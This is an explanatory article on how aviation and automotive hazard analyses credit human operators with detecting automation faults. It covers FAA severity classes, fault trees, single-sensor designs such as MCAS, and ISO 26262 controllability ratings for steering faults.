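# Human detection of automation faults as a safety assumption in hazard analysis

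## What the assumption is and where it appears in a hazard analysis

Before a machine enters service, its designers use hazard analysis to work out how it could hurt people and how likely that is. If the machine is partly automatic, the analysis usually includes a person, such as a pilot, driver, ship's officer or plant operator. The designers expect this person to notice when the automation does something wrong and correct it before anyone is harmed. This expectation is the detection assumption. It matters most for single-sensor functions, which act on one sensor's reading without comparing it with anything else and so cannot detect on their own that the reading is false.

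The assumption also appears in law. The US airworthiness rule for autopilots, *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, forbids hazardous loads and deviations from the flight path, in normal operation and after a malfunction, assuming the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The paragraph does not specify this period in seconds.

### A false reading, with and without a pilot

Suppose an airliner has an automatic trim function that holds the aircraft near a chosen speed. Trim here means the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which determines whether the nose tends to rise or sink. When the aircraft flies too fast, a motor turns the stabiliser to raise the nose and slow the aircraft, and when it flies too slowly, the motor turns the stabiliser the other way. The function gets its speed reading from a single probe.

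The aircraft is climbing away from the runway at its selected speed of 180 knots when the sensor behind the probe fails and its reading jumps to 280. The computer calculates an excess of 100 knots and commands nose-up trim. The nose rises and the aircraft slows down. Normally the falling speed would end the command, but the reading stays at 280, so the motor runs until the stabiliser reaches the end of its travel. The wing now meets the air at too steep an angle and loses its lift, so the aircraft stalls 1,500 feet above the ground.

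If an alert pilot is flying, she feels the nose come up, sees the trim wheel turning, pushes the control column forward, cuts power to the trim motor and trims by hand. The passengers notice a steep climb. Real trim systems can also run away like this, and Flying's *Autopilot Trim* gives sensor failure as a cause.

### How analysts take the example apart

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough and defines most of the vocabulary. A *failure* is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. A sensor that goes dead has failed, and so has one that reads 280 knots when the aircraft is flying at 180. A mistake in the trim software is an *error*, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. A *failure condition* is the effect on the aircraft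 and the people on board, in a given phase of flight and given weather, regardless of which parts caused it. "The trim drives the nose up just after take-off" is a failure condition, and either a broken sensor or a stuck relay could cause it. Engineers use *hazard* more loosely, generally to mean a state from which harm can follow, such as a stabiliser at its nose-up stop when the aircraft is slow and low.

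The *functional hazard assessment* comes early in the design. Analysts go through the functions rather than the parts, write down each way a function could be lost or go wrong, and grade the result, in aviation on a scale of five severity classes from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". They need not know yet how many probes the trim will have. For the invented trim, a few lines might look like this:

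| Failure condition | If the pilot corrects it | If nobody corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Trim drives the nose fully up after take-off | Steep climb, a minute of hard work (major) | Stall near the ground (catastrophic) |
| Trim drives the nose fully down in cruise | Loss of height, some passengers hurt (major) | Dive beyond the design speed (catastrophic) |
| Trim creeps nose-up in cruise | Speed slightly low for some minutes (minor) | Stall at altitude (catastrophic) |

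The last column has the same class on every line, so the class carried forward depends on the middle column. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative". An analyst who writes "major" on the first line has made a judgement about a pilot, and the later probability calculations start from that judgement.

A *failure modes and effects analysis* starts with individual parts and works up to the whole system. For an airspeed sensor, for example, the analyst lists the ways it can fail (dead, stuck, too high, too low, drifting) and traces each failure to its effect on the aircraft. The FAA cautions that these lists typically include only the dominant failure modes, and that an obscure one can matter.

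A *fault tree* starts at the outcome and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the outcome is the stall after take-off. Below it, an AND joins two branches: the trim runs nose-up, and the pilot does not stop it. An OR divides the trim branch, because a high sensor reading, a stuck relay or a software error would each be enough. Adding a second sensor and comparing the two would put an AND in the sensor branch, since both would have to read high at the same time. With one sensor, the only AND in the tree is the one joining the trim fault to the pilot's failure to stop it.

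The pilot's chances also depend on how the malfunction develops. The FAA's guidance on autopilots and related systems, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), distinguishes hardovers from slowovers. In a *hardover*, a control goes to full displacement in a brief time, and the main concern is the effect on the flight path, the structure and the occupants. In a *slowover*, the control moves away from the correct value over a relatively long time, and the concern is that the crew will recognise it late. In the invented trim system, a 100-knot jump in the airspeed reading causes a hardover, while a drift of two knots a minute causes a slowover. The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) notes that the speed and extent of a runaway depend on the monitors and limiters around the actuator, so the same broken sensor can cause a much more violent runaway in one aircraft than in another.

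A *silent fault*, or latent failure, gives no sign when it occurs. Suppose the airspeed sensor freezes at 250 knots while the aircraft cruises at 250. The reading stays correct until the speed changes. Or suppose the contacts of the pilot's cut-out switch weld together. Nobody finds out until the trim runs away and the switch does nothing, and by then the pilot, whom the analysis relied on, has lost her main remedy. If a latent failure could combine with another failure to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA wants designers to eliminate it as far as practical. For latent failures that remain, one accepted limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can go unnoticed should not exceed 1/1000. A switch that fails once in a million hours could then go 1,000 hours between checks.

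### Why designers use one sensor

The FAA lists five ways to contain an autopilot failure: monitoring, isolating the fault and reconfiguring, redundancy, limits on authority (how far the function may move the actuator), and intervention by the crew. Redundancy, such as a second sensor, is often the obvious remedy, but a second probe needs its own opening in the fuselage, heater, wiring and place in the maintenance schedule, and it adds weight. Crew intervention is the easiest of the five to write into a hazard analysis.

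A new function on an existing aircraft tends to use whatever signals the old wiring already brings to its computer, and it can inherit the old safety argument as well. For major failure conditions, the FAA usually accepts design and installation appraisals plus a satisfactory service history if the system is similar to an earlier one. After a modification, the new analysis can be as short as a statement that the old assessment still applies.

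The crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 shows how long such a design can stay in use. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, displayed −8 feet during the approach, and that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, cut thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. Nine people died. According to Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash*, Boeing already had a software fix, which it installed on aircraft built after 2006 and made optional for older ones, though it did not work on some of those. Albright, in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, writes that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could trigger this thrust reduction in flight but reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. He adds that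 the same aircraft had gone into the same mode on two earlier flights. Those episodes must have ended safely, since the aircraft was still flying in February 2009, and it is easy to count such outcomes as support for the assumption that crews will detect the fault.

The least obvious reason for using one sensor is that a second one makes the function disconnect more often. When two probes disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so the cautious response is to switch the trim off. If each probe fails once in 100,000 hours, one or the other fails about once in 50,000, and the crew loses the trim twice as often as with a single probe. Harmless differences between the probes add false disconnections. These are a nuisance, and a sudden handover can itself be a hazard. The FAA says an autopilot should be free from unexpected disengagement, and *SE032*, a set of recommendations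 on autoflight design, recommends monitors that do not disconnect an autopilot while it is properly correcting a deviation.

When two sensors disagree, a third can show which one is wrong, because the faulty reading will differ from the other two. This requires three sources for every measurement. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot built for a simulated air taxi, which gets its position from satellite navigation, laser ranging and inertial measurement. When tall buildings degrade the satellite signal, the software identifies the reading that disagrees, uses the other two and notifies the pilot.

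People in the industry disagree about when one sensor is enough. The best-known dispute is over MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down based on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the congressional investigation, Boeing incorrectly assumed that pilots could overcome any MCAS malfunction. Shepardson and Rucinski reported for Reuters that Keith Leverkuhn, the former 737 MAX programme manager, defended the single sensor to the same investigators after two crashes had killed 346 people.

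### Where the person enters the analysis

The reduction that an analysis grants because of an expected human action is called credit, and it can enter in three places.

In aviation, the assumption usually lowers the severity class of a failure condition. The FAA gives the crew's ability to recognise a failure condition and temper its effects as an example of an alleviating factor. For a trim system with a single sensor, crediting the pilot in this way decides whether the design is allowed, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophic failure condition, however reliable the sensor is. The design is therefore ruled out if a runaway trim is classed as catastrophic, but it may be acceptable if the pilot's expected response lowers the class to "major". The failure condition then only has to be about as rare as once in 100,000 flight hours.

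Credit can instead lower the required integrity of the equipment, meaning how reliable it must be and how rigorously its makers must design and check it. Car makers do this directly by rating controllability, the ability of drivers and others at risk to avoid harm after a malfunction. For aircraft the reduction is indirect, because the FAA ties the rigour of development to the severity of the possible effects. An analyst who lowers the severity class therefore also reduces what the software team has to prove.

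The person can instead appear as a safeguard with a probability of failure, such as an operator counted among a process plant's protection layers. If the trim's sensor reads high once in 100,000 hours and pilots miss the runaway one time in 100, the fault tree gives an uncorrected runaway once in 10 million hours. Assuming that pilots miss only one runaway in 100 lowers the calculated rate as much as a sensor a hundred times more reliable would. The FAA does not consider such estimates of crew error feasible at present. If the crew can recognise the indication and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew corrects the fault satisfactorily, which in a fault tree amounts to a failure probability of zero.

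These credits can assume either that the pilot will respond to an alert or that the pilot will detect the fault without one. If the invented trim system compared two probes, it could switch itself off and sound a chime when their readings disagreed, and the pilot would only have to take over. With one probe, the system cannot distinguish a true 280 from a false one, so it sounds no chime. The pilot has to discover the fault from the aircraft's behaviour while the panel shows the trim system working normally. An experiment that times people from the chime onward therefore reveals little about how they would perform without it. Alerts can also fail, and the FAA treats the loss of an alert as a separate failure condition, classified as "major" unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

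Even when a fault is announced, the analyst has to assume that the person responds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built this assumption into their mathematical model, where the operator "guarantees" a response to every message about an unreliable sensor. They concede that "we cannot place requirements on a human", and they leave late or missing responses to future work. Their safety proofs therefore assume a pilot who always responds, and they deserve credit for stating this explicitly. The FAA similarly says that manufacturers who rely on the crew should identify the information that would prompt the pilot and the response they assume.

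### The assumption as an argument

Written out in full, the detection assumption has five premises:

1. After the fault begins to act, there is enough time to prevent harm, and the operator's controls are powerful enough to do it.
2. The fault gives a cue that a person can notice.
3. The operator is attending when the cue appears.
4. The operator's check does not depend on the failed sensor.
5. The operator identifies the fault and takes the right action.

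Therefore the operator will correct the fault before harm results.

The conclusion holds only if all five conditions are met, and any one of them could fail in the invented trim example. At 1,500 feet there may be too little time, or the stabiliser may overpower the column. A creep of two knots a minute may be too gradual for anyone to feel. The pilot may be reading a chart. Her own airspeed display may use the same probe, so that it also shows 280 and the rising nose looks like the proper response to excess speed. Or she may notice everything but attribute it to turbulence and leave the trim motor running.

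Where compliance depends on crew action, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that the system provides the indications, that people will recognise them, and that the required actions can reasonably be expected to succeed in time. These checks cover most of the list, but not independence from the failed sensor. That comes up in a separate passage on common causes, whose examples include the failure of sensors that provide data to several systems.

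Suppose the five premises are independent and each holds in 95% of faults. All five then hold in about 77% of faults (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and the operator fails in the other 23%. For all five to hold in 95% of faults, each would have to hold in about 99%. In the fault tree above, changing the operator's failure probability from one in 100 to 23% raises the rate of uncorrected runaways from once in 10 million hours to roughly once in 440,000 hours.

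Treating the five premises as independent is a simplification, but a fairly harmless one. The joint figure would be 95% if they always failed together and 75% if no two ever did. The choice of flights used to measure the 95% is a more serious problem. The argument is only about flights on which this sensor fails. Ice can block an airspeed probe, and a crew in icing is often also in cloud, flying on instruments and busy with other things. A pilot who would be paying attention on 95 of 100 ordinary flights may be paying attention on far fewer of the flights with a failed sensor.

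## How aircraft safety assessments credit the pilot

For airliners certified in the United States, the pilot's expected response enters the safety case mainly through section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, which covers nearly every system on board. The section is short, and manufacturers rely on an advisory circular for the detail. The circular is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way of complying. AC 25.1309-1A was the circular from June 1988 until August 2024, when the FAA replaced it with AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis*, the source of the vocabulary above. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the regulation at the same time, and the amendments have been in force since 26 September 2024.

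### The severity classes and their targets

The worse a failure condition is, the rarer it must be. The FAA sets these limits:

| Class | Aircraft and passengers | Pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No extra work | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
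| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few people badly hurt or killed | Too overloaded or distressed to do their tasks reliably | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | 10⁻⁹ |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly that many hours.

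The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that system faults caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept the number because it finds the resulting safety record acceptable, but it cautions that the targets are not accident-rate goals.

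The limits are approximate because component failure rates are imprecise. A calculated result can still be acceptable at up to twice the limit for a major failure condition, and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The FAA is stricter about averaging risk over a flight. If a runaway trim is dangerous only immediately after take-off, the manufacturer has to meet the limit for each take-off and cannot spread the risk over a ten-hour flight.

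### Why one failure may not be catastrophic

A catastrophic failure condition must meet the 10⁻⁹ probability limit, and section 25.1309 also prohibits any single failure from causing it. Analysts must assume that any one component can fail on any flight.

There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for the exception, and the FAA wrote in the 1988 circular that service experience without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". The failure of an airspeed sensor clearly does not qualify, because ice or insects can block the sensor.

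The FAA's definitions class a crew member's omission as an error rather than a failure. If a sensor fails and the pilot misses the resulting trim runaway, the accident therefore involves only one failure, even though two things went wrong. The FAA treats bad weather in much the same way. It generally rejects a design in which one failure becomes catastrophic under particular weather or operating conditions, unless those conditions are extremely remote.

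### How a catastrophic failure becomes a major one

The invented trim system shows how a single sensor gets past this rule.

1. The analyst describes the failure condition: the trim drives the nose fully up after take-off.
2. Without the pilot's help she has to class it as catastrophic, which rules out a single sensor.
3. She looks for alleviating factors and finds the pilot's expected response. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review that response. If they agree that a pilot would recognise the runaway and stop it in time, the remaining effect is a steep climb and a minute of hard work, which fits the definition of "major".
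4. She applies the requirements for a major failure condition. The limit is now 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and a sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours meets it. The ban on single failures no longer applies.

Less analysis is required as well. The FAA normally expects a detailed safety analysis, usually with numbers, for a catastrophic failure condition, but a qualitative assessment can be enough for a major one in a simple system. In that case, nobody has to draw a fault tree in which an AND gate combines the sensor fault with the pilot's mistake.

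Some version of step 3 is unavoidable. When an engine fails during take-off on a twin-engined airliner, the pilot has to use the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. If analysts assumed that nobody was flying, they would have to class many ordinary failures as catastrophic, and no airliner could be certified. The dispute is about which pilot responses are dependable enough to count, and how a manufacturer should show that they are.

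### The reliability that the credit implies

It is easy to calculate how dependable the pilots would have to be if the trim stayed in the catastrophic class and the rules allowed them to count as a second safeguard. Assume that every uncorrected runaway ends in a crash. Then:

rate of crashes = rate of sensor failures × share of failures that pilots miss

With a sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours and a limit of 10⁻⁹, this becomes:

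10⁻⁵ × share missed ≤ 10⁻⁹, so share missed ≤ 10⁻⁴

Pilots could miss no more than one runaway in 10,000. If an uncorrected runaway were hazardous rather than catastrophic, the probability limit would be 10⁻⁷ and they could miss one in 100. If it were major, they could miss all of them, since the sensor meets the 10⁻⁵ limit without pilot intervention.

In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the sensor would fail about 30 times a year. The fleet would lose an aircraft about every 333 years if pilots missed one failure in 10,000, but about every three years if they missed one in 100, the figure in the earlier fault tree.

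Testing could hardly establish such a low figure. To be 95% confident that pilots miss fewer than one runaway in 10,000, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no misses. A simulator campaign with 100 crews and no misses would support only the claim that pilots miss fewer than about three in 100. In service, this sensor would take three billion flight hours to fail 30,000 times.

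A hardware safeguard in the pilot's place would have to meet the same numerical limit. In an FAA example, a catastrophic failure condition requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. If the other, active failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the probability that the hidden one is already present may not exceed one in 10,000. The manufacturer must first show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical, then support this probability with failure rates and inspection intervals.

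The rules do not allow such a calculation for the pilot. Even if pilots responded correctly in all 30,000 of a manufacturer's trials, the FAA would still have to reject the single sensor, because one failure would cause a catastrophic failure condition. A manufacturer who instead classifies the condition as "major" in the functional hazard assessment relies on the same pilots to respond in the same way, but can have the design accepted without stating how often they fail. The analysis then omits the figure of one in 10,000, so no one reviewing it can challenge that figure.

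The main weakness of crediting the pilot through the severity class is that the assumption about the pilot is hard to check. A number in a fault tree would be uncertain, but reviewers could compare it with experiments and accident records. When a failure is classed as "major", the same assumption is only implicit in the description of the failure's effect.

### The circulars of 1988 and 2024

In 1988 the FAA had only three severity classes: minor, major and catastrophic. "Major" covered probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, and manufacturers had to agree a suitable figure with the certification office. The circular sometimes calls the more severe end of that range "severe major", which is roughly today's "hazardous".

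Under the 1988 circular, analysts were to consider "any required or likely crew action" when they classified a failure condition. The circular gives little further advice, and its one example of an alleviating factor is another system that performs the same function. The FAA now also lists the crew's response as an alleviating factor, with conditions. Analysts should check that the means of detection leaves the crew enough time to act and that the crew is physically able to do so, and should consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Crew action may alleviate a failure condition, but manufacturers should not use it "in lieu of appropriate system design, integrity, and availability requirements".

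The FAA explained the credit more bluntly in 1988. It said that calculating the probability of crew errors was not feasible and that, "therefore", reasonable tasks are those for which "full credit can be taken", because one can realistically expect the crew to perform them correctly. This inference is odd, since not knowing how often people make a mistake is no reason to assume that they never do. The 2024 circular keeps the view that quantification is not feasible but drops "therefore" and "full credit".

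The FAA also now lists pilot response time among the factors to consider, whereas the 1988 text mentioned only the time available. (Flight tests of autopilot faults have often assumed a three-second delay in cruise.) After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress had passed a 2020 law asking for clearer documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers should now ensure that the flight manual includes every crew action they used to lower a severity class. Under the 1988 text, they could leave out an action that counted as "normal airmanship", so an analyst could rely on a pilot's response to a runaway trim even if the manual never described that response.

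The new passage on assumptions may matter most. In it, the FAA tells manufacturers to identify and justify the assumptions behind an analysis. If they cannot validate an assumption that decides whether a failure condition is acceptable, they should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion does not depend on the assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended written guidance of this kind for designs that use new technology. The trim system's designers could not show that their conclusion is independent of the assumption, because the failure condition is major if the pilot responds and catastrophic if she does not. They would have to produce evidence about how pilots respond or add a margin, such as a second sensor.

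The amended regulation also tightens the duty to inform the crew. The FAA added that crews must be able to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner", as Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities had requested. The proposed wording required "the applicant" to provide information, and Canada pointed out that documents or training could satisfy this. The final version requires the airplane and its systems to provide the information. The FAA rejected Canada's proposal that the class definitions mention how hard a pilot has to work to keep control, with "considerable" compensation for major conditions and "intense" compensation for hazardous ones. It replied that the definitions already cover crew workload and that a change would make them differ from the European ones.

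### Whether the FAA's statements fit together

In its 2024 circular, the FAA rejects numerical estimates of crew error but allows credit for crew action in quantitative assessments. These positions can be reconciled if the credit is all or nothing, with no intermediate figure such as one miss in 100. If specialists judge that the crew can recognise the failure and act without exceptional skill or strength, the calculation uses the zero probability of crew failure described earlier. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

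Once reviewers find the crew's task reasonable, analysts can count an unknown rate of crew error as zero. This is consistent as a procedure but hard to defend as an estimate, because an analyst who cannot tell whether pilots miss one fault in 100 or one in 10,000 has no grounds for choosing zero. The FAA is more careful with weather. It publishes accepted probabilities for many conditions, such as one flight in 100 for a headwind above 25 knots during take-off or landing. Where it has no accepted figure, as for air colder than −70 °C, manufacturers have to use a probability of 1 unless they can justify a lower one.

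The instruction to consider inaction and delay does less to correct this than it first appears to. The FAA says a situation may count as an "unsafe system operating condition" if a missing or late response would have a severe effect. The crew must then be informed, but the circular does not say that the failure condition must move to a higher class. The information need not come from an alert, since the aircraft's behaviour can provide it. In the trim example, a manufacturer could consider the pilot who does nothing, conclude that she needs a warning, argue that the rising nose is the warning, and still use only one sensor.

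The rule that crew action must not replace proper design has a similar problem. If the analyst has already credited the pilot to lower a failure condition's class to major, and with it the required integrity, a single sensor satisfies the "appropriate" requirements, and the manufacturer can say that the pilot has replaced nothing. The rule constrains the design only if someone first determines what the system would need without the pilot's help. The circular requires analysts to examine crew inaction, which naturally leads to that question, but it does not require them to answer it before crediting the pilot.

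By definition, a "hazardous" condition may leave the crew too impaired by distress or workload to perform its tasks accurately or completely. The FAA nevertheless asks the manufacturer to show that the remaining capabilities of the aircraft and crew will keep the condition from becoming catastrophic. These statements are compatible if the crew has only a few simple tasks left, but an analyst who relies on a complicated recovery is assuming abilities that the crew may no longer have.

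Airliner accidents caused by system failures are rare, and engineers apply these rules alongside redundancy, testing and training, so the FAA can fairly argue that the method has worked. But that record covers whole aircraft, and most of their critical functions do not depend on a pilot catching one bad sensor. It therefore provides little evidence about the functions that do.

### Other rules that limit the credit

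Flight controls have their own rule, section 25.671, which requires an aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single failure in the flight control system, and after any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable. According to the FAA, this is functionally equivalent to the rule on catastrophic failures in section 25.1309. Before the 2024 amendments, section 25.671 also said the aircraft must do this "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". Gulfstream asked the FAA to keep those words, but the FAA removed them from the regulation and relied on the accompanying advisory circular, which includes them in its definition of continued safe flight and landing.

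An analyst may not assume that the pilot has exceptional skill or strength, so a recovery that only a test pilot could fly, or that needs more force than an ordinary pilot can apply, earns no credit. In 1988 the FAA included this limit in its definition of "catastrophic", which covered any failure condition that prevented continued safe flight and landing by a pilot without exceptional skill or strength. But the standard concerns what pilots can do once they know what is wrong. A pilot who has not realised that the trim is running away will not press the cut-out switch, even though pressing it takes little skill or strength.

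Section 25.672 addresses detection more directly. It applies to stability augmentation and other automatic or power-operated systems that an aircraft needs to meet the rules on flying qualities. If a failure could be unsafe when the pilot is unaware of it, the aircraft must give a warning that she can clearly distinguish without having to watch for it. She must also be able to make the first correction by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way, again "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The aircraft must remain safely controllable after any single failure of the system, even at the approved speed and altitude that are worst for that failure.

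If section 25.672 applied to the invented trim, relying on a single sensor would be a problem because the system cannot warn of a false airspeed reading that it cannot detect. The manufacturer would have to add a monitor, such as a comparison with another source, or argue that the failure is safe even if the pilot does not know about it. If the aircraft flies acceptably without the trim function, however, section 25.672 does not apply and the case returns to section 25.1309.

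A manufacturer can satisfy the rule for thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, by showing that the aircraft remains controllable if a reverser deploys in flight. Since 2024 the FAA's regulation has also allowed the manufacturer to show that such a deployment is extremely improbable, an option the agency had previously accepted case by case. A manufacturer who chooses this option must assume that the aircraft would be incapable of continued safe flight and landing, and cannot assign a lower severity by suggesting that the pilots would probably cope.

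The MD-11, an earlier design, combined the two approaches. Boeing showed that pilots could control the aircraft after a reverser deployed in flight at some combinations of speed and altitude, and relied on the reverser's reliability for the rest. On 21 June 2023, a reverser on a FedEx MD-11 deployed in flight.

If the thrust-reverser rule applied to the trim system, its maker would have to demonstrate that the aircraft can be controlled after a runaway or design the system as if every runaway destroyed the aircraft. Designing to that assumption would rule out a single sensor. A demonstration of control would still leave open whether a pilot who did not know a runaway was coming would notice it in time.

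## How car safety standards credit the driver

Car makers credit the driver more openly than aircraft manufacturers credit the pilot. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* requires them to rate the driver's ability to deal with each malfunction. Each rating stands for a share of drivers, so an outsider can ask whether the evidence supports it. The document is part of ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles other than mopeds. Analysts can apply its rules at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen the hardware.

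### Severity, exposure and controllability

As in aviation, the analyst first lists the ways a function can go wrong. She then places each malfunction in a driving situation, such as travelling at high speed on a motorway, and rates three things.

*Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often cars are in the driving situation being assessed. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), rated high-speed driving on a divided highway E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time there. *Controllability*, the ability of the driver and others at risk to avoid the harm, runs from C0 ("controllable in general") to C3 ("difficult to control or uncontrollable").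 For a steering fault, nearly all the credit for controllability goes to the driver.

Together the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). A level below A, called QM for quality management, means the manufacturer's normal quality procedures are enough.

The official table is easiest to remember as the sum of the digits in the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses this shortcut for the top level, where S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10. A rating of S0, E0 or C0 leads to no ASIL.

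The digits count equally, so one step of controllability changes the total as much as one step of severity. A malfunction that could kill someone can still be rated QM if the situation is uncommon and drivers can easily cope (S3, E2 and C1 add up to 6). The analyst rates each hazard in every situation and keeps the highest level.

### Unwanted steering at high speed

In a car with electric power steering, a torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and a motor adds force in the same direction. The steering column still connects the driver to the road wheels, so the driver can pull against the motor. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues call this link a key element of the design. If the sensor fails at 120 km/h on a motorway and the motor steers the car towards the central barrier, the severity is S3 and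 the exposure is E4, so controllability decides the level.

If the motor can use its full force, many drivers will be unable to hold the car, and the analyst has to choose C3. The designers can improve the rating by limiting the force, so that more drivers can overpower the motor. The standard's hardware requirements then change as follows:

| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Level with S3 and E4 | Share of hardware failures that may be dangerous and uncaught | Limit on dangerous hardware failures per hour |
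|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D | 1% | 10⁻⁸ |
| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C | 3% | 10⁻⁷ |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B | 10% (recommended) | 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |

Suppose the steering electronics fail once in a million hours. The torque sensor has no monitor and fails dangerously once in 20 million hours, while monitors cover everything else. The sensor then accounts for 5% of all failures, which is acceptable at ASIL B. At ASIL C the designers would have to catch at least two in five of the sensor's dangerous failures, and at ASIL D more than four in five. In practice they would probably add a second torque measurement and compare the two. But if the analyst can justify C1, the car can keep its single, unmonitored sensor.

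Monitors can fail silently too, so the standard also limits the share of the remaining failure rate from hidden faults to 10% at ASIL D, 20% at C and, as a recommendation, 40% at B. Becker and colleagues' lane-centring study lists typical ways to meet such requirements, including redundant measurement paths, an auxiliary processor that checks the main one, and periodic tests for hidden faults.

This trade between drivers and hardware is roughly consistent. Suppose a million cars are each driven 300 hours a year, and steering faults occur exactly at the hourly limit and always at high speed. At ASIL D, the fleet has three faults a year, which cause three crashes if no driver copes. At ASIL C, it has 30 faults a year, which also cause three crashes if 10% of drivers fail to cope. At ASIL B, it has 30 faults a year, which cause about one crash every three years if 1% of drivers fail. The cheaper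 hardware adds no crashes as long as the driver percentages are right. If 14% of drivers failed in a car that its makers had rated C1, the fleet would have about four crashes a year.

Monitoring helps mainly by replacing a wrong output with no output. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) shows this for a Thyssenkrupp power-steering unit with two microcontrollers. If both controllers shut down, the driver loses the assistance and the steering becomes heavy. If one keeps running on wrong data undetected, the car steers itself, and the analysis assumes that the driver loses control.

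The rating also depends on what else in the car still works. Becker and colleagues point out that unwanted sideways motion may get a lower level when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because the analyst assumes that the driver can still steer.

Controllability can also influence how designers divide their effort. According to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), designers may reasonably put more effort into detecting a fault than into avoiding the failure, provided the driver can find out about it very quickly. The unmonitored torque sensor in the example would not meet that condition.

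### Driving tests with steering faults

Early in a project, analysts often answer the controllability question with a worst-case estimate. In *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards*, Reinelt and Lundquist (2006) describe the more precise question that comes later for active steering: how large a deviation in wheel position a driver can control, and for how long. Active steering can turn the road wheels by a different amount from the one the driver asked for. When a component fails, the wheels deviate from the position the system commanded, and engineers can measure the deviation's size and duration. The permitted deviation cannot be zero, because even a healthy steering controller always leaves some small error. Reinelt and Lundquist wanted to connect the definitions of controllability in safety standards with the driving tests that steering developers had recently begun to run.

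The size and duration of a fault determine how far the car moves. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. If a fault pushes it sideways with a constant acceleration of 1 m/s² and the driver does nothing, it reaches the line after 1.3 seconds. At 3 m/s² it takes 0.75 seconds. If a monitor switches the motor off after a tenth of a second, the driver has only a small jerk to correct, even if the fault is violent.

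To test whether drivers can handle a steering fault, engineers program the steering to produce one of a chosen size and duration while a driver performs a set manoeuvre on a closed track. The driver does not know when the fault will come, and passes by keeping the car in its lane. The engineers then vary the fault until they find the largest one that enough drivers can handle.

The drivers need to be ordinary motorists, because professional test drivers react faster and know what a steering fault feels like. They also need to be new to the fault, because someone who has felt the wheel jerk once will be ready for it the second time. Twenty runs by one person are therefore much weaker evidence than one run each by 20 people. Even a first run probably overstates how well people would react on the road, because a volunteer on a test track is wide awake, has both hands on the wheel and suspects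 that something will happen.

The most detailed recent guidance is ISO 19725, *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*, published in May 2026. A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors read the driver's input, one motor turns the road wheels, and another creates the resistance the driver feels. ISO notes that the technology is not yet widespread in mass-produced cars.

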